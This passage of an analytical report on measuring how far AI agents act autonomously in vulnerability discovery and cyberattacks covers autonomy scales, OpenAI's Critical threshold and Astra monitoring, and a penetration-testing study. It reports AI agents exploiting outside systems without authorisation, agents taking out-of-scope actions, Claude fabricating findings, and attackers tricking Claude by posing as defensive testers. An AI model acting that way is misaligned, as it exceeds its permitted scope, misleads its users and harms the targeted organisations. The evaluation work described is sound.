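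The **share of decisions** made by the user and by the model comes closest to what people usually mean by autonomy, but it is the hardest to measure because someone has to decide what counts as a decision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it).

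The same data show how much these measures can differ. A typical coding session had about four prompts, each followed by around ten actions. One could describe the human's contribution to that session as 9% of all prompts and actions (4 of 44), 20% of the execution decisions, or 70% of the planning.

The number of actions per prompt also depends on the person writing the prompt. In sessions Anthropic rated expert, each prompt led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 in novice sessions. A long stretch without intervention can therefore be partly due to a well-written instruction, which is another reason to record the exact wording of prompts.

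For most evaluations, a coded list of interventions and an estimate of human minutes would be the most useful pair of measures. The share of actions can supplement them. The share of decisions is worth the effort when people dispute who found the flaw, provided that the evaluator publishes the list of decisions.

### What "80 to 90%" was a percentage of

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It reported that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but its publications describe that work differently. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) applies the figure to "tactical work" and puts human engagement at 10 to 20% of "total effort", while a shorter Anthropic post applies the 80 to 90% figure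 to "the campaign".

Tactical work is only the hands-on part of the campaign, such as scanning a network or testing passwords. Beyond that, people chose the victims, built the attack framework and persuaded Claude to take part by pretending that the work was defensive testing. They also approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take.

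The full report includes two example timelines that allow a rough check of the 10 to 20% figure. In one, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a human operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. Pairing the low estimates together and the high estimates together, the operator supplied about 3 to 5% of the time, well below 10 to 20%. But the post also estimates that each intrusion campaign had four to six critical decision points that required a human, so the human share of those decisions was 100%.

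Anthropic based its percentage on the campaign's tempo, request volumes and patterns of activity. These are reasonable evidence that no person was typing each command, but a poor measure of how much the people and the AI each contributed. An agent that repeats a failed login a thousand times increases its share of the requests without achieving anything. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic could see only their use of Claude, not any checking they did elsewhere.

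The figure may well be right for hands-on work, but Anthropic's description of which steps needed approval is more useful because a reader can compare it with another case. An evaluator who gives a percentage should state what was counted and out of what total, for example "the agent issued 198 of the 200 commands, and a person made two of the three decisions to change approach".

### Inferring steering from an attacker's traces

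Investigators of a real attack have to work with whatever the attacker left behind. They had unusually good evidence from a September 2026 intrusion, which Amazon reported in November. Amazon's threat intelligence team found an attacker's control panel for Cairn, an open-source penetration-testing harness, exposed to the internet without a password. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), the panel showed the agents' task settings, prompts and run history.

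The prompts gave network addresses and the goal of gaining command-line access. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, quotes Amazon's conclusion that the agents worked "without the operator choosing each next step". They mapped a medical-imaging application used at a university and reached the point of exploiting an unknown flaw in about 11 minutes. The history also included failures, such as a run of 148 actions over 16 hours that achieved nothing. Success stories usually leave out such runs, which help show how selective a reported result is.

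From records like these, an investigator can establish the starting information, the order and timing of the agents' actions, and any later instructions sent through the panel. The records also show that the human operator gave the agents a connection into a second university's network in a later session, which counts as "inform" and probably "steer" in the six-type scheme. The 11 minutes cover only the first stage, because full administrator access came in a separate session, according to The Hacker News.

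The operator's work outside the panel is harder to recover. The history can show that a new session began, but not whether the operator first spent an hour studying the previous one. It also can't rule out that the operator already knew of the flaw. Amazon called the flaw a zero-day because it found no fix, advisory or earlier mention of it, which is evidence only that the flaw wasn't publicly known. The prompts supplied only targets and a goal, and the agents then explored the application step by step, which is better evidence that they found the flaw themselves.

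Greig quotes a Gambit Security researcher who says that Cairn has "no internal structuring for cybersecurity". If so, its built-in guidance would be closer to that of a minimal loop than a staged pipeline. An investigator would still want to check whether this operator had modified it.

Most victims have much less evidence, because they see only the traffic that reaches their own systems. Fast, continuous activity suggests automation, but a conventional script can produce that too, and traffic doesn't contain the prompts. People and agents may also work side by side. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* describes an attacker who used the Chinese model DeepSeek for some attempts and worked manually on others. Investigators from Unit 42, a threat research team, confirmed data theft from three systems and command execution on 11 more, but those totals cover both kinds of attempt. An investigator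 would have to match each success to a particular session before crediting it to an agent. Without the prompts, the investigator can report only that no steering was observed, which doesn't establish that there was none.

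## Assigning a level of autonomy

A coded log of interventions can run to hundreds of entries, so people who compare systems usually want a single grade. The most detailed grading scale for vulnerability research comes from Lbath and colleagues, three of whom work at NIST. They based its structure on the engineering society SAE's levels of driving automation, which rate a car by how much of the driving the human still has to do.

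### Four tasks and six levels

Each grade covers one of four tasks:

- Discover: report weaknesses that prove to be real, without a pointer to a candidate flaw.
- Validate: confirm or reject a candidate flaw, and produce a proof of vulnerability if it is real.
- Patch: write a fix that removes the cause without breaking the software. A fix that passes the tests and blocks the original proof can still fail this standard.
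- Validate patches: accept correct fixes and reject wrong ones, even when the wrong ones pass the tests.

The scale stops at the proof and has no level for what an attacker does next, such as moving through a network. Within each task, the autonomy level depends on the work left to the human. The examples below are invented and use the address-card program.

| Level | What the system can do | Example |
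|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing in the task | The evaluator finds the flaw alone |
| A1 | Advise a person who performs every action | The model suggests trying long names, and the evaluator makes the card and runs the program |
| A2 | Carry out specific steps that a person sets | The evaluator says, "Make a card with a 40-byte name and run the program on it" |
| A3 | Plan and run the whole task, except for preparing each target or recovering when stuck | The agent works alone until the program rejects its cards, and the evaluator tells it why |
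| A4 | Complete the task on a given target without human intervention | The agent gets the program and one instruction, and delivers a valid report |
| A5 | Choose its own targets, work across many of them over long periods and recover from its own failures | The agent decides that the address-card program is worth examining |

Three companion scales qualify each level. Correctness is precision as judged by whoever receives the results, such as a maintainer or an independent reviewer. Access describes who could use the system at the time, and evidence describes how far an outsider can check the claim.

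| Scale | Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | C0 | Most delivered results do not hold up |
| | C1 (capable) | Most hold up, but each is still worth checking |
| | C2 (expert) | Results hold up as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten if nobody has published an expert rate |
| | C3 (audited code) | Expert precision on code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years |
| Access | T1 | Only the organisation that built the system |
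| | T2 | Selected partners, or customers who buy through a sales contact |
| | T3 | Anyone who signs up |
| | T4 | Anyone, because the model's weights are open |
| Evidence | E1 | The builder's own report |
| | E2 | A report with checkable details, such as named targets, advisories or logs |
| | E3 | Confirmation by an independent party |

For example, Lbath and colleagues grade Mythos Preview's discovery of flaws as A4 and C3, at tier T2 with evidence E3. The model searched long-audited code without human intervention, and only selected partners could use it. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of its 1,752 assessed findings.

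### The rules behind a grade

An autonomy level counts only if the results reach at least C1. Without this rule, a program that flagged every function in a codebase would earn A4 for discovery, because it would produce its false alarms without human help.

Lbath and colleagues record recall (the share of existing flaws that a system finds) and the share of targets on which it delivers anything, but neither affects the grade. An agent that reports two flaws a year and is right both times could therefore look like an expert. Another rule reduces this risk by requiring supporting evidence before a small sample can set a level. A report that gives its total over hundreds of results can set one alone.

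Checking the results afterwards doesn't lower the autonomy level, but that rule doesn't cover a person who has to click before the agent may continue. On a strict reading of "without any human intervention", a mandatory click rules out A4 even if the person approves everything.

A5 requires the agent to choose its own targets, so the finalists' systems in the AI Cyber Challenge would not qualify. They ran for days across many projects and had to recover from their own failures, but the organisers had picked the projects. The scout agents in OpenAI's Linux pipeline didn't choose their target either, since they only selected files within a kernel that staff had assigned. An evaluator using A5 should therefore say whether "target" means a file, a project or an organisation. The evidence for A5 comes from July 2026, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI found and exploited unknown flaws in outside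 systems without human direction. Nobody had authorised this, so a higher level is not necessarily a better result.

Two more rules affect many published claims. A company's private harness takes the harness's access tier, even if it runs on a public model. Results on targets that somebody built or seeded for an evaluation, including most results from the AI Cyber Challenge, count only as supporting evidence.

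### Other definitions of autonomy

Mayoral-Vilches's 2025 taxonomy also has six levels and borrows from SAE, but it grades a tool by how much of a security assessment the tool covers: planning, scanning for flaws, exploiting them and mitigating them.

- Level 0: the professional uses no tools at all, which he considers practically impossible.
- Level 1: the professional uses conventional tools and makes every decision.
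- Level 2: a language model suggests a plan, and the person carries it out.
- Level 3: the system runs complete attack sequences in well-defined scenarios, but people handle edge cases, validation and mitigation.
- Level 4: the system aims to cover all four activities with minimal intervention, under human oversight.
- Level 5: the system handles every security task in all conditions without a person.

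The numbers in the two scales are not interchangeable. Lbath and colleagues give A4 for discovery and validation to an agent that finds and exploits a flaw alone but repairs nothing, while Mayoral-Vilches's table puts the same agent at Level 3. His Level 5 is also much harder to reach than their A5, because an agent that can choose its own targets may still be unable to handle every task in all conditions.

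He counts later review as human participation, so a system cannot reach Level 5 if a person can veto its results. A mandatory click during the work limits it to Level 3 "at most". He places XBOW and CAI, an open-source framework he helps develop, at Levels 3 to 4. His rule suits a buyer who wants to know whether a tool still needs staff. It is less useful for measuring a model, because it treats a reviewer who rejects nothing the same as one who rejects half the reports.

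Carlini and colleagues use "fully autonomously" to mean that no human was involved in finding or exploiting the FreeBSD flaw after the initial request. That matches the independence of A4 for those two tasks. However, one success can't show precision, because a model could exploit one flaw fully autonomously and also deliver a hundred false reports. The evidence for the grade is therefore the 90.6% confirmation rate.

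OpenAI's definition has the most serious consequences. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- With tools, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical real-world systems, without human intervention.
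- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

The first condition requires A4-level independence in discovery and validation, plus a breadth that A4 doesn't require. An agent could earn A4 on address-card programs and still fall far short of Critical. The second condition goes beyond proving a flaw to include the attack itself, so the scale by Lbath and colleagues isn't enough to judge whether an agent meets it.

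The table compares what each definition allows people to do.

| Definition | Before the run | During the run | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4 (Lbath and colleagues) | Choose the target, build the harness | Nothing | Check results |
| A5 (Lbath and colleagues) | Build the harness | Nothing | Check results |
| Level 5 (Mayoral-Vilches) | Build the system | Nothing | Nothing that could veto a result |
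| "Fully autonomously" (Carlini and colleagues) | Make the request, build the harness | Nothing | Not covered |
| Critical, first condition (OpenAI) | Supply tools | Nothing | Not covered |

OpenAI has also described its threshold more loosely. *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced that a model called Astra had met the threshold, summarises it as working "without a person guiding each step". A person who rescues an agent once an hour is intervening but isn't guiding each step, and Lbath and colleagues would give that agent A3. Evaluators should therefore test against the wording of the threshold, not the summary.

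### What a laboratory must do at the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework has a lower threshold, "High", which mainly requires safeguards before release, along with security controls during development. At Critical, the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development". An internal group of leaders recommends what to do, management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI therefore judges both whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether its own safeguards are sufficient.

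The first test of these rules came in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Without waiting for proof, the company paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter controls, isolated its test environments and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

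According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring took roughly 20% of the computing power used by the work it covered. If the monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, but it attributes that pause partly to the July attacks, so the two weeks can't be treated as a delay caused by crossing the threshold alone.

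On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, and *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. In practice, "halt further development" meant a partial pause of a few weeks, because the obligation ends once the company has specified adequate safeguards.

The published evidence for the decision shows Astra's ability more clearly than its independence. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Both tests start from a known flaw, so they mainly measure validation, although Astra also found and used two zero-days during the second one. The main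 evidence for discovery comes from "expert-led assessments", in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI doesn't say how often the experts intervened, even though the first condition of the threshold depends on it.

Thresholds based on independence can also miss dangerous systems. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary, objected that the High threshold requires "automating" cyber operations, although AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it can automate their work. The objection applies to Critical too, because an agent that needs one hint a day fails the no-intervention condition even though a skilled attacker could easily supply the hint. The commentary also said Critical sounded "extremely high", but Astra met it less than 17 months after OpenAI published the framework.

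Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so an evaluator should check which version applies. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal obligations in California and the European Union and partly overlaps with the one being rewritten.

### Grading three cases

To grade a case, the evaluator identifies, in order, the task, what was left to the human, the precision of the results, and the access tier and evidence.

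Calif's 44-prompt session on FreeBSD is fairly easy to classify, and A3 fits it better than A2. The session started from a published flaw, so the task was validation and it gets no grade for discovery. The operator prepared the environment, rejected four approaches and told the model which method to use four times. A2 would require the operator to have specified the steps throughout, but the model worked for about four hours with the operator away for much of the session, so it must have planned much of the work itself.

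The correctness grade has to stay open, because one working exploit doesn't give a rate and can't set a level without supporting evidence. The access tier is T3, since anyone could sign up for Claude Code with Opus 4.6. The evidence is E2, because Calif named the flaw and published its prompts.

A3 and A4 are harder to tell apart. Suppose the agent proves the flaw in the address-card run described earlier, where the evaluator prepared the target, gave one instruction and never intervened. The run then matches both the A3 description, that a person "still prepares each target", and the A4 description, that the agent completes the task "on a given target without any human intervention".

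Preparation can be hard work, which is a reason to assign A3. In Calif's session, 13 of the 44 prompts concerned the environment. In favor of A4, Lbath and colleagues themselves give that level to Mythos Preview, whose harness starts with the target already running in a container. Very few published results would reach A4 if ordinary preparation meant A3.

The evaluator can settle this by asking whether the preparation did part of the task. Compiling a program doesn't help anyone find the flaw in it, so this run should be graded A4. If the evaluator had written a small test program that passed names directly to the faulty routine, the search would have been much narrower, and A3 would be fairer. The evaluator can also ask whether the same preparation would work for the next target, which is probably true of a general build script but not of a test program for one routine. The evaluator should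 write this interpretation down before grading, because somebody else could reasonably choose the other one.

The rest of the grade requires results from more than one program. If the agent worked on 20 prepared programs and delivered 15 reports, and reviewers confirmed 12 of those reports, its precision would be 80%, or C1. The five programs without a report wouldn't affect that figure. If the harness was private, the tier would be T1, even with a public model.

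The third case is XBOW's bug reports, where the task is discovery. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submission, which Lbath and colleagues treat as later checking, so the level is A4. The reports are rated C1 because 72% of those closed proved genuine. The tier is T2, and the evidence is E1 because XBOW published the figures itself.

The 72% is the weak point because the staff had already removed some reports. If they had discarded 44 false reports for every 100 they submitted, exactly half of the agent's reports would have been genuine (72 of 144). If they had discarded any more, most of the agent's results would have been wrong, and the A4 would not count. The rule about checking works well when the check only measures the results, but here the check also filtered them. Lbath and colleagues disclose the review and calculate that without XBOW, the first A4 for discovery would date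 from August 2025 instead of June.

### How consistently people grade

Lbath and colleagues used AI agents to grade published results, then checked the grades by hand. Their map has 16 cells, one for each combination of the four tasks and four access tiers. Each cell contains dated steps that record when a system first reached a given level and correctness. Two separate automated runs scored every cell and agreed in 83% of comparisons on whether a level had been reached. One agent then argued for higher grades and another for lower ones. A third judged their proposals with their source hidden, accepting 34 and rejecting 30.

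Two of the authors first graded the 16 most recent cells themselves and agreed with the automated pipeline on the autonomy level of only 10 (63%). The disagreements led them to write down preferences they had not yet stated, including the rule that a small sample needs support from other evidence. The pipeline then regraded everything under the written rules, and the authors reviewed the new map.

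| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Authors and pipeline, highest level in each cell, before stating the rules | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| Authors and pipeline, highest level in each cell, after stating the rules | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Authors and pipeline, level of each step | 107 of 119 (90%) |
| Authors and pipeline, level and correctness together | 82 of 94 (87%) |
| The two authors with each other, level of each step | 88% (kappa 0.83) |

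Written rules probably helped a great deal, but the rise from 63% to 94% overstates their effect. In the first round the authors graded the cells themselves, while in the second they reviewed grades the pipeline had already assigned, and people tend to accept an answer they are shown. The authors had also written the rules in response to disagreements on the same map, which resembles tuning a harness on its test targets. The 16 cells are not independent judgements either, because a system that anyone can use also counts at the more restricted tiers, so one source can settle several cells.

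The agreement between the two authors is more informative. A kappa of 0.83 with 88% raw agreement implies that they would have agreed by chance about 29% of the time, so the high agreement doesn't come from giving nearly everything the same level. But both raters had helped write the rules, and an outsider with only the published definitions would probably agree with them less often. Most of the difficulty is likely to be in borderline cases, such as those between A3 and A4.

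When the authors and the pipeline disagreed on level and correctness, their grades were never more than one level and one category apart. A one-level difference between two systems graded by different people could therefore come from the graders. An evaluator can test for this by having a second person grade a sample without seeing the first person's grades. Standard kappa counts every disagreement equally, so weighted kappa, which penalises a three-level gap more than a one-level gap, suits this scale better.

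### What a level hides

The levels are ordinal, with no fixed distance between them, so an evaluator can't average an A3 and an A5 into an A4. Cutting rescues from 40 to one leaves an agent at A3, while removing the last one raises it to A4, even though the first change saves far more human work. The grade also doesn't measure how often an agent works at its level. Mythos Preview found its most serious OpenBSD flaw once in a thousand runs, and a model that found it every time could get the same A4.

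Built-in guidance is invisible too, so moving a hint from the chat into the harness can turn an A3 into an A4.

Grades that combine autonomy with correctness also don't always have an obvious order. For patching with open-weight models, the highest grade based on direct evidence from real software is A2 with expert correctness (C2). When Lbath and colleagues add benchmark results, the grade becomes A4 with C1. They consider this higher because they rank autonomy first, but a maintainer who has to review every patch might prefer the system that needs more direction and makes fewer mistakes.

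One system can also have different levels for different tasks. An agent might find flaws alone (A4), write patches only when a person specifies the change (A2) and contribute nothing to checking those patches (A0). Calling it "an A4 system" would mislead someone who planned to let it repair software unattended, because it works at A4 only when finding flaws.

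## How much steering changes the results

An autonomy level describes what a person still had to do, but not how much that person's help changed the results. Measuring that effect requires two sets of runs on the same task, one with steering and one without. Few published results include both. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that varied something similar to steering, or from comparisons where several things changed at once.

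### Testers with a model, testers without one, and a model alone

The penetration-testing study by Yu and colleagues comes closest to a controlled test. They recruited 40 testers and paired them mainly by experience. They randomly assigned one tester in each pair to use Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the other to work without any language model. Each tester had eight hours and an identical copy of the network, and knew only an entry address and which parts they were allowed to test. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself, with the same scope and budget.

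Experts scored each confirmed finding from 1 point (information with no demonstrated impact) to 8 points (complete control of a machine). Points per finding in the table are the mean score divided by the mean number of findings.

| | Testers with the model (20) | Testers without a model (20) | Agent alone (1 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
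| Points per finding | 4.3 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Reached a finding on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Out-of-scope actions | 505 in total | 8 in total | 73 |

The model clearly helped the testers who had it, as they outscored their unassisted partners in 18 of the 20 pairs. But the highest score (158) came from someone working without a model, and the unassisted group made 16 findings, one of them critical, that the assisted group missed.

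That comparison measures how much a model helps a person. To measure the person's contribution, an evaluator has to compare the assisted testers with the agent working alone. The agent did better on one of the two main outcomes and worse on the other. It scored ten points higher than the average assisted tester and almost twenty higher than the median (56.5), but it never got past the outer part of the network, while 13 of the 20 assisted testers did.

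The scoring explains much of this. The network had one outer zone and three internal zones behind a firewall, and a finding earned the same points in any of them. An agent could get a high score by finding many modest flaws in the outer zone. The lone agent did roughly that when it kept exploring one web application, which produced valid findings but no way deeper into the network.

One of the assisted testers started on the same application. When progress stalled, the tester told the model to switch to a different application, and the model reached the internal network from there. Twelve of the 13 assisted testers who got inside entered through that second application. The useful steering was deciding where to spend the remaining time, which needed little technical detail.

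The tester's persistence also affected the results. In one session the model concluded that it had exhausted every route, but it found another way in after the tester told it to keep looking. In a different session the model reached a similar conclusion, the tester believed it, and the test ended. Human ideas didn't always help. Two unassisted testers broke in through a network gateway, but the attempt failed when an assisted tester directed the model to try the gateway.

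The agent took 73 out-of-scope actions when working alone, and 16 of the 20 assisted testers took fewer, so a person usually seems to have restrained it. But 15 assisted testers went out of scope at least once, compared with two testers who had no model, and four of the assisted testers accounted for 87% of the 505 out-of-scope actions. Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the scope through network controls, because neither written instructions nor a person watching reliably prevented these actions.

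### How far those results go

The lone agent ran only once, so its failure is weak evidence that it needs a person. Even with the same 65% chance of getting inside as the assisted testers, it would fail in 35% of runs. After one failed run, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the agent's true success rate is below 95%. If it had failed in all of 20 runs, that limit would be about 14%.

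The study randomised access to the model, not the amount of steering. Testers who intervened more scored higher (a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). Steering may have helped, or successful sessions may have given people more to decide. The largest share of interventions, 31%, came after the agent had already gained access somewhere and was trying to extend it. Individual cases are also inconclusive. Of two testers who each used about 500 million tokens, one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. A third tester scored 126 with only 27 interventions, but used about three times as many tokens.

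The model that Yu and colleagues used was also mid-range by late 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The institute reported in December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that the models did so unaided in every completed run, although a set-up error had given them extra starting access. Yu and colleagues' single run isn't enough to conclude that agents in general need a person to get deep into a network.

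Network testing also differs from zero-day discovery. A network tester repeatedly chooses between routes, and human redirection helped with those choices. Finding an unknown flaw in one program may depend more on reading the code closely, so a person's sense of when to move on could help less there.

### Starting information as steering given in advance

A hint given in the first prompt can help an agent as much as the same hint given during the run. Evaluators should therefore test the effect of starting information like that of any other steering, by varying it while keeping everything else the same.

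Some benchmarks are built to measure the effect of steering by varying how much information the agent gets about a flaw. CyberGym, which asks agents to reproduce known flaws in open-source projects, has four levels. At the hardest, the agent gets only the source code. The easier levels add a written description of the flaw, then details of a crash it caused, then the patch that fixed it. CVE-Bench includes a description of the flaw in its one-day setting but not in its zero-day setting. In BountyBench, the information ranges from none to a full account of one vulnerability.

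The gaps between these levels depend heavily on the model. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from under 20% on CyberGym at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. CyberGym's standard level supplies a written description of the flaw, so the score mostly reflects reproducing a flaw that somebody has already described, although Anthropic describes it as finding vulnerabilities. An agent that scores 85% can gain at most 15 percentage points from better information, compared with 80 for one that scores 20%. Effect sizes from 2025 models are now out of date, and an evaluator who needs one should measure it again on the current model, preferably starting with only the source code.

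Search costs give a rough idea of how much money is saved by telling an agent where to look. Carlini and colleagues paid under $20,000 for the thousand runs on OpenBSD, and the run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50. If someone had told them which file to search, and the agent then found the flaw in one run out of ten, the expected cost would have been about $500, a fortieth of the total. They would also have missed several dozen other findings. The one-in-ten rate is invented, but the saving would be large at any plausible rate.

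Security researcher John McIntosh used AI agents to find two zero-days in a Windows service. In *To the Frontier and Back Again* (2026), he explains that he hid the service's name while one of the flaws was unpatched, because anyone who knew the name could have used their own AI to look for the flaw. He thinks even hints can now be enough for that.

A patch is about the most detailed starting information an agent can get short of the exploit itself. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls it "a roadmap to the bug" because it shows which lines the maintainers thought they had to change. SecurityWeek reports that in Anthropic's N-day tests, Mythos Preview produced 16 working exploits for Firefox and Windows within hours. Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards switched off, also produced working exploits but did less well.

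Built-in guidance can have an even larger effect. In research that Anthropic described in 2025, six models tried to attack ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, and none completed a multi-stage attack on any of them. With a toolkit called Incalmo, models succeeded on nine of the ten. The researchers had built some of its tools with those networks in mind, so part of the improvement came from their knowledge of the test. The result is also outdated, and the unaided successes at the UK institute suggest that the best models no longer need this kind of help.

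### The FreeBSD comparison

One FreeBSD flaw allows a comparison between guided and unguided work. Opus 4.6 exploited it during Calif's 44-prompt session, while Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found and exploited it after a single request. Carlini and colleagues also compare the two, writing that for Opus 4.6 "succeeding required human guidance".

The two efforts differ in almost every respect that an experiment would hold constant.

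| | Calif's session | Anthropic's search |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| Harness | Interactive session with an operator | Automated search, plus a request for exploits |
| Starting information | Public advisory for this flaw | FreeBSD's source code, with no pointer to a flaw |
| Goal | Exploit one known flaw | Find serious flaws and exploit them |
| Human input after the start | 43 further prompts | None, by Anthropic's account |
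| Time | About 4 hours of model work | Several hours, across hundreds of files |

These confounds favour different sides. Calif's model was weaker, but it started with the advisory and could skip the search, while Anthropic's stronger model had the harder task. These two results alone can't show how much of the difference came from the 43 prompts.

The word "required" also goes beyond the evidence. Calif's prompts show that Opus 4.6 received guidance, and the four rejected approaches suggest that some of it mattered. To show that the guidance was necessary, someone would have to give Opus 4.6 the same advisory without guidance, preferably many times.

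Another experiment by Carlini and colleagues better isolates the model's effect. They gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked for working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Both models had the same starting information and nobody steered either one, so the difference between the models probably explains most of the gap. The gap may differ on FreeBSD, where the flawed code lacked several defences that would normally have blocked the exploit.

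The sharpest published criticism is flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026). This blog post raises several objections:

- Opus 4.6 produced an exploit three days after the advisory, with about four hours of work, so the newer model's achievement is not exceptional.
- Small open-weight models can recognise the flaw when somebody shows them the code.
- The flaw came from code that FreeBSD shares with another project, which fixed its own copy in 2007. Mythos Preview may have learned of that fix in training and simply recalled it.
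- People wrote the harness and pointed it at FreeBSD, which isn't what most readers understand by "fully autonomously".

The first objection leaves out the operator. The model worked for four hours, but it had an advisory and a person who corrected its plans. The objection about recall is more serious for anyone who uses zero-days to rule out memorisation, because a flaw that is unknown in one project can already be public in a related one. But flyingpenguin shows only that the old fix existed, not that the model used it, and the fix wouldn't have contained an exploit. Removing the 2007 fix from the training data would be impractical, so an evaluator would do better to check whether each zero-day resembles a flaw already public in a related project.

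Updates to the flyingpenguin post summarise Carlini's email replies to the blogger. Carlini confirmed that he had used Mythos Preview to find the flaw, and the blogger corrected the post. Carlini also said that the main claim was about exploiting the flaw, not detecting it. This answers the point about small models fairly well, since recognising a flaw is very different from exploiting it.

Carlini's description of the workflow differs from Anthropic's, however. According to flyingpenguin, he adapted a discovery harness from Linux to FreeBSD and started it, and the model ranked this flaw as the most severe. He then pointed the model at a separate exploitation harness. Anthropic's post describes one harness with an extra request for exploits. If the emailed account is right, a person started the second stage, and the full log would show how the flaw was chosen. If Carlini only passed on the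 top-ranked flaw, a script could have done the same, and the model's independence is unaffected. If he chose the flaw himself, he made a decision between discovery and exploitation, and the phrase "after the initial request" would not quite fit.

Flyingpenguin also writes that someone directed the harness at the FreeBSD component that contained the flaw, but Anthropic's post and Carlini's reply, as relayed, both describe a search of FreeBSD as a whole. A person who chose the component would have done much of the discovery, while one who chose only the operating system would have left nearly all of it to the agent.

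### What experts contribute

In April 2026, Anthropic's staff were still helping Mythos Preview make its browser exploits more severe. One exploit became an attack that let a malicious site read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

By October, Anthropic was reporting similar attacks with much less human help. Its *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presents five attack chains that an unreleased model built, each against a different browser or operating system. The Safari chain lets a malicious website read data from other sites, and the Chrome chain combines four flaws to run code outside the browser's sandbox. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) quotes the company as saying this took "initial prompting" and "little human involvement".

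This may be a steep fall in the need for experts within six months, but as The Hacker News points out, Anthropic doesn't break down what people did at each step. "Little" could mean one approval or a week of occasional hints. Google's release notes credit some of the Chrome fixes to an Anthropic researcher "assisted by Claude". That wording names the person first, but credit lines follow custom and are poor evidence of who did what. Terms such as "one-click" and "little to no user interaction" describe what the victim has to do, not how much people steered the AI.

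Experts outside the AI labs can get similar results from public models. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that XBOW built a three-flaw Chrome exploit in six days with AI assistance. Comparing this guided work with Anthropic's chain has the same weakness as the FreeBSD comparison, because the model, the harness and the flaws all differ.

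James Kettle makes the strongest case for expert guidance. He is director of research at PortSwigger, which makes web-security tools, and has spent four years studying HTTP desync attacks, in which two servers split the same stream of web requests at different points. He built the HTTP Terminator for the Black Hat conference in August 2026. *Can AI invent new attack techniques?* (Hughes, 2026) describes it as an autonomous system that invents attack techniques and tests them on live websites. The system follows Kettle's own research process. The podcast Risky Business says it generated and tested tens of thousands of candidate techniques, including some working ones that Kettle had never thought of.

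Kettle's summary (PortSwigger, 2026) attributes several discoveries, including a new class of vulnerability he calls Shared-Parser Confusion, to a "discovery cascade" in which each finding becomes the starting point for the next. He concludes that an expert can be "a massive amplifier" for an AI research system. Much of that amplification comes from built-in guidance, so counting interventions would miss it. Measuring it would require running the same system on the same websites with a generic method instead of Kettle's.

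Expert guidance can also make results worse. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, highlights Kettle's observation that giving a model more context can make it less creative, because it stays too close to known techniques. A detailed hint could therefore help a model find a familiar type of flaw but make it less likely to find a new one. An evaluator who tests hints only on familiar types would miss this effect.
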